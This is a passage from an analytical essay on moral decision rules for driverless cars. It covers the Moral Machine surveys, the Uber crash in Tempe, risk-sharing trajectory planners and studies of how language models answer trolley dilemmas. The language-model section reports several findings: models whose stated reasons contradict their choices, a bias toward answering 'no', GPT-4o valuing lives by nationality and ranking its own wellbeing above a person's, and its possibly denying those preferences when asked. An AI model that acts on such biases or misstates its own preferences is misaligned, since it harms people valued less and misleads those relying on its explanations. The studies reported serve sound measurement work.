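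Harris is surely right that public agreement with a preference does not make it permissible to act on it. If most people favoured executives over homeless people, a homeless pedestrian would have no less reason to object to a car that acted on this preference. But it is doubtful that Awad and colleagues think otherwise. They say that the public's preferences should not necessarily be the main arbiter of policy, and that governments need not let cars favour children. Harris's objection applies better to Noothigattu's system, which does whatever the modelled public prefers once technical and legal options run out. Even there, *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* observes that the designers call the system's decisions "credible" but never quite say that they are ethical.

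Awad and colleagues defend their project by arguing that even a solution ethicists agreed on would be useless if citizens disliked it and refused to use the cars. This practical concern is also a moral one if driverless cars would prevent many deaths. It gives designers a reason to avoid rules that people can't stand, which is much weaker than a reason to adopt whichever rule gets the most votes.

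The practical argument also needs evidence about what would put people off the cars, which the Moral Machine did not collect. If the aim is to get people into the cars, their buying habits matter more than their moral opinions. Bonnefon's surveys suggest that buyers would favour cars that put passengers first, whereas visitors to the Moral Machine slightly preferred to spare pedestrians. Pedestrians also can't opt out by refusing to buy a car.

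Awad and colleagues predict a strong backlash the first time a car that gives children no priority kills some of them. They may be right, but there is also evidence that favouring one group over another causes anger. Paulo and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara, who found that people were more outraged by a car that deliberately killed members of a particular group than by one that chose at random. This held even when the car spared the group they favoured.

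### Asking the people who build the cars

Experts might agree more than the public does. For *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 people who design, deploy or regulate driverless cars, 33 of whom had worked directly on developing them. The interviews used two cases. In the first, a car comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. The interviewers gave no details about the pedestrians and asked the experts what they would want to know. In the second, a boulder falls in front of a car, which must either hit it and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. The interviewers then varied the details to see whether each expert would change their mind.

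| What the experts appealed to | Number of experts |
|---|---|
| Saving more people | 17 |
| The rules of the road | 10 |
| Who was responsible or had accepted the risk | 10 |
| The character or social value of the people | 5 |
| Protecting the occupant | 3 |

Some experts appealed to more than one of these. Thirteen kept their original view in both cases, and eight changed it in both. Eight experts would not let the car hit the pedestrian on the pavement, however many occupants the interviewers added, because the occupants had chosen to travel and the pedestrian had not agreed to the risk. One applied this reasoning to children in the car, saying that their parents had accepted the risk for them. That seems a poor reason to say the children had accepted it.

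Even those who wanted to save more people had different reasons. Two thought that a car should steer towards one person rather than a group because a group's movements are harder to predict. Another suggested that it might sometimes be better to aim for the group, since the car would be unlikely to hit everyone in it. Tests could help settle these experts' disagreement about what would happen in a crash. The five who asked about character disagree with the others about what matters. One wanted to know above all how valuable each person was to society, much as the Seattle committee had.

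The interviewers adapted their questions to each expert, and nearly all the experts worked in Western countries, so the counts can't show how experts in general rank these considerations. Six of the 46 avoided the choice. One of them said that a car could toss a coin if it couldn't tell the victims apart, but that the technology should stop if it needed to do so more than very rarely.

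## What language models choose

Researchers now test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on trolley cases. These models have no programmed rule for weighing lives, but they usually answer, and their answers follow patterns. The patterns are hard to interpret because small changes in a question can change or even reverse them.

### A rule nobody wrote

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a very large collection of text. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, explain that such models tend to repeat the most common patterns of wording in that text. Human writing also carries values and moral judgments, as Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Road Rage Against the Machine*. A model that can predict how a story about a child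 and a pensioner in a burning house will continue has learned something about whom people save first. Its training text probably also includes a good deal of discussion of trolley problems. According to *A moral Turing test*, even the old GPT-3.5 models judged cases like the footbridge differently from cases like the switch, as people do.

Developers then train the model to be a helpful assistant, often by having people rate its answers and making answers like the highly rated ones more likely. This training can add other habits, such as declining to choose between victims.

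A language model works somewhat like a decision rule, since it takes a description and returns a choice. But nobody can look the rule up, so researchers have to infer it from many answers. The model picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time.

### Seventy-five models and ten thousand crashes

In *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, Takemoto (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on the Moral Machine's crash scenarios. The models broadly shared the human preferences for saving people over pets and more lives over fewer. But they tended to be more uncompromising, so where most people lean one way, a model may choose that way almost every time.

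In January 2026, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) reported a much larger study. It tested 75 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and others on 10,000 generated crash scenarios, which varied the same nine factors as the human survey. Versions that reason at length before answering were given only the first 5,000 scenarios, because those versions took longer. The models ranged from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

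For each model, Takemoto calculated the nine gaps that Awad and colleagues had calculated for people, such as how much more often it spared the young than the old. The model's distance from the human average is then

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²],

where each m is one of the model's gaps and each h the human one. Larger models were closer to the human average, but the distance shrank slowly, in proportion to size to the power of −0.10. A model ten times as large was about 21 per cent closer, so halving the distance takes a model roughly a thousand times as large. Size accounted for about half of the variation between models.

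Reasoning before answering also brought models closer to people, mainly the small ones. The fitted equation implies these effects:

| Parameters | Effect of reasoning on distance from the human average |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 30% smaller |
| 10 billion | 20% smaller |
| 100 billion | 9% smaller |
| 1,000 billion | About the same |

A model can get closer to the human average without choosing better. On age, a model that tossed a coin would be slightly closer than one that always sided with the majority and spared the young. The human gap was 0.49, so the coin-tosser, with a gap of 0, would be 0.49 away, while the other model, with a gap of 1, would be 0.51 away. A model can also get closer by favouring executives over homeless people, as visitors to the website did in the crashes but mostly not on the sliders. Takemoto says the measure compares models with the average respondent, not with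 any universal moral standard.

### Case 1 or (A)

A more basic problem is that the answers may depend on how the question labels the two outcomes. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated part of Takemoto's first study with a small Llama 2 model and got almost identical results. They then changed only the labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Nearly all of the model's preferences reversed, and it almost always chose (B) or gave no usable answer.

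Oh and Demberg also found that Takemoto's program had not spread the characters evenly between the two labels. If elderly people appear more often in Case 1, a model that tends to choose the label "Case 1" will seem to have a preference about age. When they corrected the imbalance, some models no longer showed significant preferences on several factors.

The 2026 study follows the earlier study's procedures, so labels may explain some of the distance between its small models' choices and people's. Takemoto expects other prompts to change the numbers but not the overall trend. That may well be right, but testing each crash with both sets of labels and in both orders would better settle the question.

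Oh and Demberg discarded answers that picked neither case. Llama 2 sometimes replied that it could not choose because people would die either way, which the researchers consider a good response in principle. The measured preferences therefore come only from answers in which a model chose.

### Telling a model which theory to follow

Companies that build products on a language model usually write instructions for the model, and these can greatly change its moral choices. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, tested this with 27 dilemmas from *Absurd Trolley Problems*, an online quiz. Some are standard, such as the choice between one worker and five. In others, the player chooses between five people and the player's own life savings, five people and the *Mona Lisa*, or a cat and five lobsters.

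The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. They told each model that it was an ethics expert and, in nine of ten versions, named a moral outlook to guide it. Each model had to answer yes to pull the lever or no to leave it, and explain why. This gave 14 × 27 × 10 = 3,780 answers.

| Outlook in the instructions | Pulls the lever | Explanation contradicts the answer | Divergence from players' votes |
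|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 82% | 5% | 0.82 |
| Virtue ethics | 80% | 5% | 0.73 |
| Altruism | 76% | 6% | 0.72 |
| Fairness and equality | 67% | 6% | 0.68 |
| None | 66% | 8% | 0.76 |
| Deontology (duties and rules) | 63% | 14% | 0.77 |
| Egoism | 61% | 8% | 0.76 |
| Safety first | 44% | 7% | 0.75 |
| Obedience to law | 37% | 7% | 0.74 |
| Loyalty to family | 31% | 9% | 0.78 |

A divergence of zero would mean that the models' answers matched the votes of the quiz's players exactly. Changing the outlook moved the share of lever-pulling from 31 to 82 per cent but hardly brought the models closer to the players. Without a named outlook, even the best-matching models agreed with the majority of players in only 59 per cent of the dilemmas, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance.

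The models' choices shifted even more in individual dilemmas. They sacrificed five strangers to save a best friend 81 per cent of the time when instructed to be loyal to family, compared with 13 per cent when instructed to be fair. One line of instructions can therefore switch the models from something like saving the greater number to saving the person with the closer relationship.

In about one in seven of the answers on deontology, the model gave reasons for one choice and made the other. For instance, it wrote that one must never harm the innocent and then chose to pull the lever. An engineer who checked only the explanations would be wrong about what the model had chosen in those cases.

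Reasoning helped less here than in Takemoto's study. It made some models from Alibaba and Google about seven percentage points more likely to pull the lever, but it did not bring their choices closer to the players'. The two studies use different dilemmas and compare the models with different people, so their findings can both be right.

### The pull of inaction and the word "no"

In Ding and colleagues' study, "yes" always meant pulling the lever, so a model biased toward answering yes would look like one biased toward intervening. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) separated the two tendencies in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*. They compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, some about self-interest and the greater good, others about breaking a moral rule to produce a better result. A second study used 490 people. According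 to 404 Media, the four models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5.

Compared with the people, the models were more altruistic when self-interest was at stake and more inclined to do nothing when breaking a rule would do more good. All of the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", whichever action "no" stood for.

404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A typical model answers no when asked whether to leave the call and help, but also answers no when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help, so its two answers recommend opposite actions.

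Asking a model both whether it would act and whether it would hold back allows a researcher to measure the effect of wording separately from a bias towards inaction. Suppose a model chooses to act 20 per cent of the time when asked "Do you act?" and 60 per cent of the time when asked "Do you hold back?" Wording alone causes the 40-point difference. The model acts 40 per cent of the time on average, so if people act half the time, it also has a 10-point bias towards inaction compared with them.

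PsyPost reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that both biases persisted when the researchers moved to more natural situations. People also tend to prefer inaction, and some philosophers would defend that preference in the footbridge case. It is harder to defend letting a death depend on whether the question contained "stay" or "leave".

### Exchange rates between lives

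The most widely discussed measurements are of the value rule. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, estimated how many lives from one country a model would trade for a life from another. Their method has four steps:

1. They describe two outcomes, such as different numbers of people from two countries surviving an illness, and make the model answer "A" or "B". They repeat each question and swap the order, because a model without a clear preference may always pick the same letter.
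2. They give each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and look for the values that best predict the answers. The probability of choosing x over y is Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), much as in Noothigattu's voting system.
3. For each country, they fit a curve to the utility of saving N people: U(N) = a ln N + b.
4. They find the numbers of people at which two countries' curves give the same utility.

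By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Arctotherium's *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates* gives the full order, from most to least valued, as Nigerians, Pakistanis, Indians, Brazilians, Chinese, Japanese, Italians, French, Germans, Britons and Americans. The model valued one Nigerian life at about twenty American lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o might deny preferring one country's people if asked directly.

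They argue that such results are more than noise. When they compared 23 models on 500 varied outcomes, the largest models almost never preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. Larger models' preferences were also more alike, which the researchers suggest may be because their training text overlaps. In *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, Xu, Zhu and Yan also found significant biases when they varied protected attributes in 50,400 trials with nine models.

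The third step calls for some caution because the exchange rate depends on the slope of the curves as well as the gap between them. If two countries' curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of (b₁ − b₂)/a. With a gap of 0.5 between the b values, a slope of 1 gives a rate of 1.6, but a slope of 0.2 gives a rate of 12. A shallow slope means that the number of survivors hardly affects the model's choices. An alarming exchange rate can therefore come from a strong preference between countries, or from a weak preference combined with a shallow slope.

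The curve also conflicts with the number rule when outcomes are uncertain. A model that maximised the expected value of ln N would be indifferent between saving ten people for certain and a gamble with equal chances of saving a hundred people or one, although the gamble saves 50.5 people on average.

### What happens when the question changes

The forced choice is open to criticism here, as it was in the Moral Machine. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o compared every pair of 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model again favoured some countries over others. When the scale had a fifth point in the middle for "no preference", GPT-4o chose it every time.

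This shows that GPT-4o will choose an answer that treats lives as equal when one is available, much as nearly everyone in Bigman and Gray's study did for men and women. The forced answers are still meaningful, because a robot that can reach only one room has no neutral option and might favour the same nationality in every tie.

The wording of the options also affects the results. The original options mention only who survives, so a model could treat them as two pieces of news and pick the more welcome one. News of a recovery in a country with poor hospitals might be more welcome because it is more surprising, not because that person's life is worth more. A reader who reran the published code on GPT-4o got a rate of 6.2 American lives to one Japanese life. When each option also stated who would die, the rate fell to 1.7.

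Suppose Room A holds one Japanese person and Room B holds three Americans. A robot that valued one Japanese life as much as ten American lives would go to Room A and let three people die, but at a rate of 1.7 to one it would go to Room B. The order of the countries tested stayed the same after the rewording, so GPT-4o's answers probably contain some real bias, but the ten-to-one figure is a poor measure of its size.

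### Training a preference into a model

Researchers can use further training to give a model preferences they choose, beyond any it acquired unintentionally from text. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two new versions of GPT-4o, one to maximise its own payoff and the other to balance this against the Kantian question of what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The training examples came from simple economic games and did not involve cars.

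In a standard formula from the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, the second kind of agent maximises

(1 − κ) × (its actual payoff) + κ × (its payoff if the other player did the same),

where κ runs from 0 for pure self-interest to 1 for pure Kantian concern. Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. If the other player cooperates, a selfish agent defects, because 5 is more than 3. With κ at 0.6, cooperating scores 3 and defecting scores 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6, so the agent cooperates.

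The researchers then asked both versions about driverless cars. Both consistently said that a car should save more lives, but the self-interested version became less willing to buy a car that minimised deaths when family members would be riding in it. Bonnefon and his colleagues found something similar among people. The Kantian version gave the same answer about buying the car whoever the passengers were. The original GPT-4o consistently put others before itself.

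Strikingly, a small set of examples about money also affected the model's choices about life and death. But neither version of the model owns a car or has a family, so its answers about buying a car show only that it applies a pattern consistently. The method also doesn't determine which preference to install.

Mazeika and colleagues suggest taking a model's target preferences from a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot who deliberate together. As a trial, they trained a small Llama model on the votes of a simulated assembly, in which another language model played citizens with profiles based on census data. The Llama model's agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73 to 91 per cent. The trial shows that training can change a model's preferences, but not what real citizens would want.

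### From answers to actions

When a model gives advice, its answer is the behaviour that matters, because someone who asks a chatbot whether to stay or to leave may act on the reply. The bias towards "no" is therefore already a practical fault. A model's answers may not predict what it would do when controlling a robot or making decisions inside other software, and none of these experiments put a model in control of a moving machine.

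Mazeika and colleagues came closest to testing actions when they asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a given museum. The largest models named the painting with the highest estimated utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This suggests that the utilities predict more than choices between two lettered options, but the test still measured only the models' answers, not their actions.

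An agent in a burning building would have camera images, a floor plan, instructions from the fire service and a record of its previous actions. Changing "Case 1" to "(A)" can reverse a small model's preferences, and one line of instructions can cut lever-pulling from 82 to 31 per cent, so this material could easily outweigh a preference measured in a one-sentence question. It might also make the choice steadier by leaving less doubt about what the question meant. Most of these models are old. The exchange-rate and fine-tuning results are for GPT-4o, released in 2024, and nearly all of Takemoto's models date from 2024 or 2025.

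Acting also takes longer than answering. Suppose a model chooses Room B over Room C 60 per cent of the time, and the robot's software queries it anew at every step. The chance that five answers all agree is only about 9 per cent (0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵), so the robot could dither between the rooms as Winfield's robot did between two victims. Keeping earlier choices in the prompt might prevent this. An experimenter could test this by giving a model control of a simulated robot in the three-room case, changing the labels, the instructions and the people's nationalities one at a time, and recording which room the robot reaches.

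## What a driverless car can know and what it computes

The robot in the three-room case starts with every fact that the three rules need, including what each action will do to the people in danger. A driverless car has to work them out from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) as its surroundings change.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a driverless test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the car's software had classified her.

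| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
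| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car tracked Herzberg from 5.6 seconds before impact until it hit her, so it had a fairly good record of where she was. But each time the software changed her classification, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. Although she was walking steadily across the road, the software repeatedly treated her as a new object that was standing still, or as a vehicle or bicycle that would continue along its lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for jaywalkers.

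No rule for choosing between lives would have helped, because until the last 1.2 seconds the software predicted that the car would pass her. That prediction implied that nobody would die whatever the car did.

Based on the speeds in the NTSB's report, the car was about 48 metres from Herzberg two and a half seconds before impact, and could have stopped in about 42 metres without exceeding the software's own braking limits. When the software recognised an emergency, the car was about 22 metres away. Local police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop it in about 21 metres. Braking fully at once might therefore just have saved her.

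But Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, to avoid violent stops for false alarms. The company relied on the operator to take over, but she was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. When the pause ended, the software sounded a warning and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had designed it to brake hard only if that could prevent a collision, not to make one less severe.

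Volvo's emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving, would probably have done better. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, the system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact, as Fortune (2019) reported.

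### Braking for something that may not be there

The one-second pause involved a moral judgment, but not one about ranking victims. Suppose a designer thinks that hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary emergency stop, and that braking would prevent the collision. The car should then brake whenever the chance that someone is in its path exceeds 0.1 per cent. If the ratio is 10, the car should wait until the chance exceeds 10 per cent. A higher ratio protects pedestrians but subjects passengers and drivers behind the car to more unnecessary stops. With either ratio, the car can brake long before it has classified the object as a bicycle or a woman pushing one.

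In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) expects driverless cars to make decisions of this kind with a model called a partially observed Markov decision process. The car can't observe the true state of the road, so it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. It updates the belief after every action and observation, and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most total reward over time. The belief sums up everything the car has observed so far, information that Uber's software discarded whenever it reclassified Herzberg.

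### What each path costs

A planner is the part of the software that decides where the car goes next. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe one that considers the risk to everybody on the road. It works in a repeating cycle:

1. It generates many paths that the car could follow from its present position.
2. It estimates the risk to each road user on each path.
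3. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity and keeps those in the highest level available. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk falls to a lower level, so the car takes it only when it has nothing better.
4. It works out a cost for each remaining path, starts along the cheapest and begins again.

Risk means expected harm, the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network predicts where each road user is likely to be, which gives the probability. The harm depends mainly on how much a collision would change someone's speed. If A and B collide, the change for A is

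Δv = m_B/(m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α),

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. The square root gives the speed at which they meet, and the fraction divides it between them. When a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 95 per cent of that amount and the car's by 5 per cent. A second formula, fitted to US crash records, converts the change into a probability of serious injury. The planner then takes the highest risk at any moment along the path.

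Geisslinger and colleagues left out age, gender and quality of life, partly because of the law in many countries, so the planner can't follow a value rule. It doesn't take helmets into account either, so motorcyclists who wear them avoid the penalty that Goodall described. But the harm formula has no input for the number of people in a vehicle, so a minibus with twelve passengers counts as one road user, just like a car carrying only its driver.

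When valid paths are available, the cost of a path combines risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. When none is available, only risk counts. With the terms renamed for simplicity, the cost of risk is

a(T − C) + bE + cW,

where a, b and c are weights and the terms are as follows:

- T is the total risk divided by the number of road users, n.
- E is the average difference in risk between any two road users, so it is 0 when everyone faces the same risk.
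- W is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer on that path, however unlikely, raised to a power γ of at least 1.
- C is a discount for responsibility. It multiplies each person's risk by a number from 0 to just under 1, which is higher the more responsible that person is for the danger, and adds the results.

C must also be divided by n, although the printed formula omits this. Otherwise the formula would reward endangering anyone whose responsibility exceeds 1/n, but Geisslinger and colleagues say the planner must never try to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit.

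Breaking a traffic rule or driving a heavy vehicle makes someone more responsible. The NTSB found that Herzberg's crossing violated Arizona law, so her risk would have counted for somewhat less than that of a pedestrian on a crosswalk. A planner can't determine why somebody is in the road, as Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge when they contrast a careless pedestrian with one running for his life.

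### Two paths

Suppose a car can pass on the left, close to three pedestrians, or on the right, close to an oncoming cyclist. Only these four people are at risk, nobody is to blame, and γ is 1.

| | Left, near three pedestrians | Right, near one cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of hitting each person | 4% | 5% |
| Harm if hit | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Risk to each person | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Total-risk term, T | 0.015 | **0.010** |
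| Equality term, E | **0.010** | 0.020 |
| Worst-off term, W | **0.5** | 0.8 |

Total risk favours the right, as the number rule would. The other two terms favour the left, because going right puts all the risk on one person and would injure that person more severely. The car goes right only if

a > 2b + 60c.

Whoever chooses these three weights decides when reducing the total danger justifies concentrating it on one person. This is much the same question as whether the number of people saved should count.

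The weights are hard to interpret because the terms have different scales. W ignores probability, so it is far larger than T or E, and c must be very small for the other terms to matter. Raising γ from 1 to 20 changes the condition to roughly a > 2b + 2.3c. If the cyclist has run a red light and the planner discounts her risk by half, the original condition becomes a > b + 30c, and the car is more likely to pass close to her.

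People who are in no danger can also change the result, much as Room D did in the weighted scores. With c at 0 and the other two weights equal, the car goes left, because the cost is 0.025 for left and 0.030 for right. If its sensors detect four more people who are safe on either path, the costs become 0.018 for left and 0.015 for right, so the car goes right. The extra people make the three pedestrians' risks look more unequal compared with everyone else's.

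Another odd consequence of equal weights is that the car can reject a path that lowers one person's risk and raises nobody's. Suppose two people each face a risk of 0.02 on one path, while on a second path one of them faces only 0.01 and the other still faces 0.02. T is only 0.005 lower on the second path, but E is 0.01 higher, so the car takes the first path if everything else is the same. Whenever b is more than half of a, the planner can penalise a path in this way for making the safest person safer.

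Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They compared it with a selfish planner, which considered only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They examined the 100 highest risks for each group and found that the ethical planner put the car at similar risk to the selfish one but lowered the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, which suggests that passengers give up little safety when the planner also protects other people.

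The simulated accidents supported it less clearly, because the harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of accidents. They also left the responsibility term out of the test, since the simulated road users did not react to the car. In 2023 their university, TUM, said it would next test the software on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR.

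### The same manoeuvre from another driver's seat

A planner can include everyone's risk but estimate it only from the car's point of view. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driverless car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead. The car has tracked the other vehicle throughout, so it rates the manoeuvre as safe, but the other driver could not see the car approaching.

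They say that Geisslinger's planner ignores such differences, both in what each party knows and in how badly each would be hurt. The criticism about harm seems too harsh, since the formula for Δv gives the lighter party the larger change in speed. The criticism about knowledge is fair, because the planner models the car's uncertainty about other people but not their uncertainty about the car.

Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 scenarios with three versions of a planner. The egoistic version minimised the risk from the car's perspective, the altruistic version minimised the risk from other road users' perspective, and the collective version minimised the average of the two. All three were also designed to make progress along their route. At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned before another vehicle arrived, while the other two waited.

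Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to every other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic version produced the highest total risk because it greatly increased the danger to the car without making other people much safer than the collective version did. Someone who wants to save the most people therefore has a reason not to make cars too altruistic.

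The collective car was not always more cautious. It accelerated into a narrow gap between two vehicles when other drivers could easily predict its movements, but otherwise it slowed down and merged behind the second vehicle.

Tolksdorf and colleagues had to set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, at low, moderate or high, because models of how people predict what a driverless car will do are still rudimentary. The simulated drivers also never reacted to the car. Real drivers may brake when they see a car cutting in, or swerve when surprised, so the experiment can't show whether a more predictable car has fewer crashes.

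### The Ethical Decision Head

*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) proposes a component that takes over only when braking can't prevent a collision. It then keeps the car on course, swerves left or swerves right. Its input is a list of 40 numbers, including the number of pedestrians in each direction, a count that Uber's car never had.

The researchers wrote 200 collision scenarios and a codebook that gives the correct answer to each under two theories. The utilitarian answer is whichever action hits the fewest pedestrians, and the Kantian answer is always to stay on course. They recruited two people from a college population who had never studied either theory and asked them which of two responses to a crash was more ethical. A model learned from these comparisons to score responses, much as Noothigattu's voting system learned from people's choices. The component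 learned by trial and error to earn a high reward, 70 per cent of which came from this score and 30 per cent from built-in safety rules.

In the utilitarian version, the trained component matched the codebook in only 42.5 per cent of test scenarios. When the researchers replaced the human feedback with direct rewards, its accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent. They conclude that the raters had rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction instead of saving the most people, and that the component had accurately learned this.

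A taste for self-sacrifice is a doubtful explanation. The component did swerve right but never left, although left was the correct answer in half of the 200 scenarios. A taste for self-sacrifice would explain this only if sacrificing the car's passengers usually meant going right. During training, the learned score levelled off while the component's real performance kept falling, which Mbrice and colleagues interpret as overfitting to noise in the raters' answers. A program that always swerved left would have been correct half the time, so the training may have failed. The researchers accept that their findings apply only to the two raters.

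The Kantian version learned to stay on course every time, which the researchers treat only as a check that the training worked. It would be a poor test of Kantian ethics anyway, because the codebook would require the car to drive into the pedestrians ahead even if one side of the road were empty. The researchers' optional Kantian penalty is more sensible, since it applies to a swerve only when someone is injured.

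### Whether trolley cases bear on real driving

Mbrice and colleagues describe every imminent collision as a kind of trolley problem, but many people who build driverless cars think such problems hardly ever arise. In 2016 Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Alphabet's X division, said that its cars had met nothing close to one in millions of miles, according to Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed* (2016). David Twohig, who used to work for the driverless car company Waymo, went further in August 2026. The French website Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* sceptically reports his view that the problem is a myth, because in theory a driverless car could never be in a situation where it can't prevent an accident.

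The scepticism is justified. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 14 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. If a child runs out from behind a van 10 metres ahead, the car can't stop in time. To stop within 5 metres, it would have to be travelling at 30 km/h or less, and to stop within 1 metre, at about 13 km/h or less. A car could rule out such accidents only by driving very slowly past every parked van. Geisslinger and colleagues note that a car that took no risks would not move.

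An unavoidable collision isn't a trolley problem if braking in a straight line is clearly best. Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle ran into the test car. In the incident closest to a choice between two collisions, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane and the operator steered away into a parked car. Dilemmas involving deaths must be much rarer, but a few million miles of testing can't show that they never happen, since ordinary driving in the United States causes only about one death per hundred million miles.

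Human drivers can also cause one collision by misjudging the risk of another. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes a test driver who reacted to what he thought was an imminent crash and contributed to a different one. A car that swerves to spare one person could make the same mistake, which is a practical reason to be cautious about acting on verdicts from trolley problems.

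Another objection to the trolley problem, from Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, is that real driving involves uncertain outcomes that develop over time, not one sudden choice between two known results (2016, as summarised by Chen, Chu and colleagues in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, 2026). They want designers to share risk fairly instead of writing rules about whom to sacrifice. Roff agrees that a car makes a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. She adds that a car which learns from rewards would need hundreds or thousands of practice runs at trolley cases, and someone would first have to specify which answers were right.

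The Tempe crash supports much of this. Herzberg would probably have lived if the software had remembered her earlier positions or braked without waiting, and deciding whether to save one person or five would not have revealed either fault. Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) argues that asking whose death is acceptable distracts from creating a future in which nobody dies on the road. How to create that future seems the better question for a government deciding how to spend money on road safety.

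But numbers can still conflict with other considerations when nobody is certain to be hurt, as in the two-path example. Roff argues that if cars must respect rights, they may not kill anyone and trolley cases are unnecessary, and that if cars add up harms, the numbers determine the choice. However, a ban on killing can't settle the choice when every available path might kill somebody, and most people accept neither an absolute ban nor a simple count.

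Several writers defend trolley cases. Roff quotes the philosopher Patrick Lin as saying that the cases isolate questions such as whether numbers matter, and that programmers bear more responsibility than drivers because they have time to get the answer right. Geoff Keeling, who criticised Leben's algorithm, replied in 2020 to four arguments that the cases are irrelevant, including that such crashes will not happen. Norbert Paulo thinks the cases apply directly to crashes that resemble them. He thinks they can also bear on other crashes, by counting against moral principles that give the wrong verdict on the trolley.

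Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan moved the argument from single crashes to whole fleets with their statistical trolley problem. A car that gives a cyclist more room may have to drive closer to oncoming traffic. Suppose that, over a year, a fleet that leaves cyclists a narrow gap kills six cyclists and one passenger, while a wide gap would kill two cyclists and four passengers. Whoever sets the gap chooses how many people die and how the deaths are split between cyclists and passengers, even though no car picks a victim. The number rule favours the wide gap because six people die instead of seven, while a rule that puts passengers first favours the narrow gap because one passenger dies instead of four.

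This is a good answer to the claim that trolley-like choices are too rare to matter, because cars overtake cyclists all the time. It also brings the two sides closer together. Roff wants people to question the objectives engineers give their cars, and the gap a car leaves when it overtakes a cyclist depends on those objectives. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* quotes a researcher who rejects the idea of a car deciding whose life is more valuable, but agrees that a car sometimes can't meet its obligations to all road users and its passengers at once.

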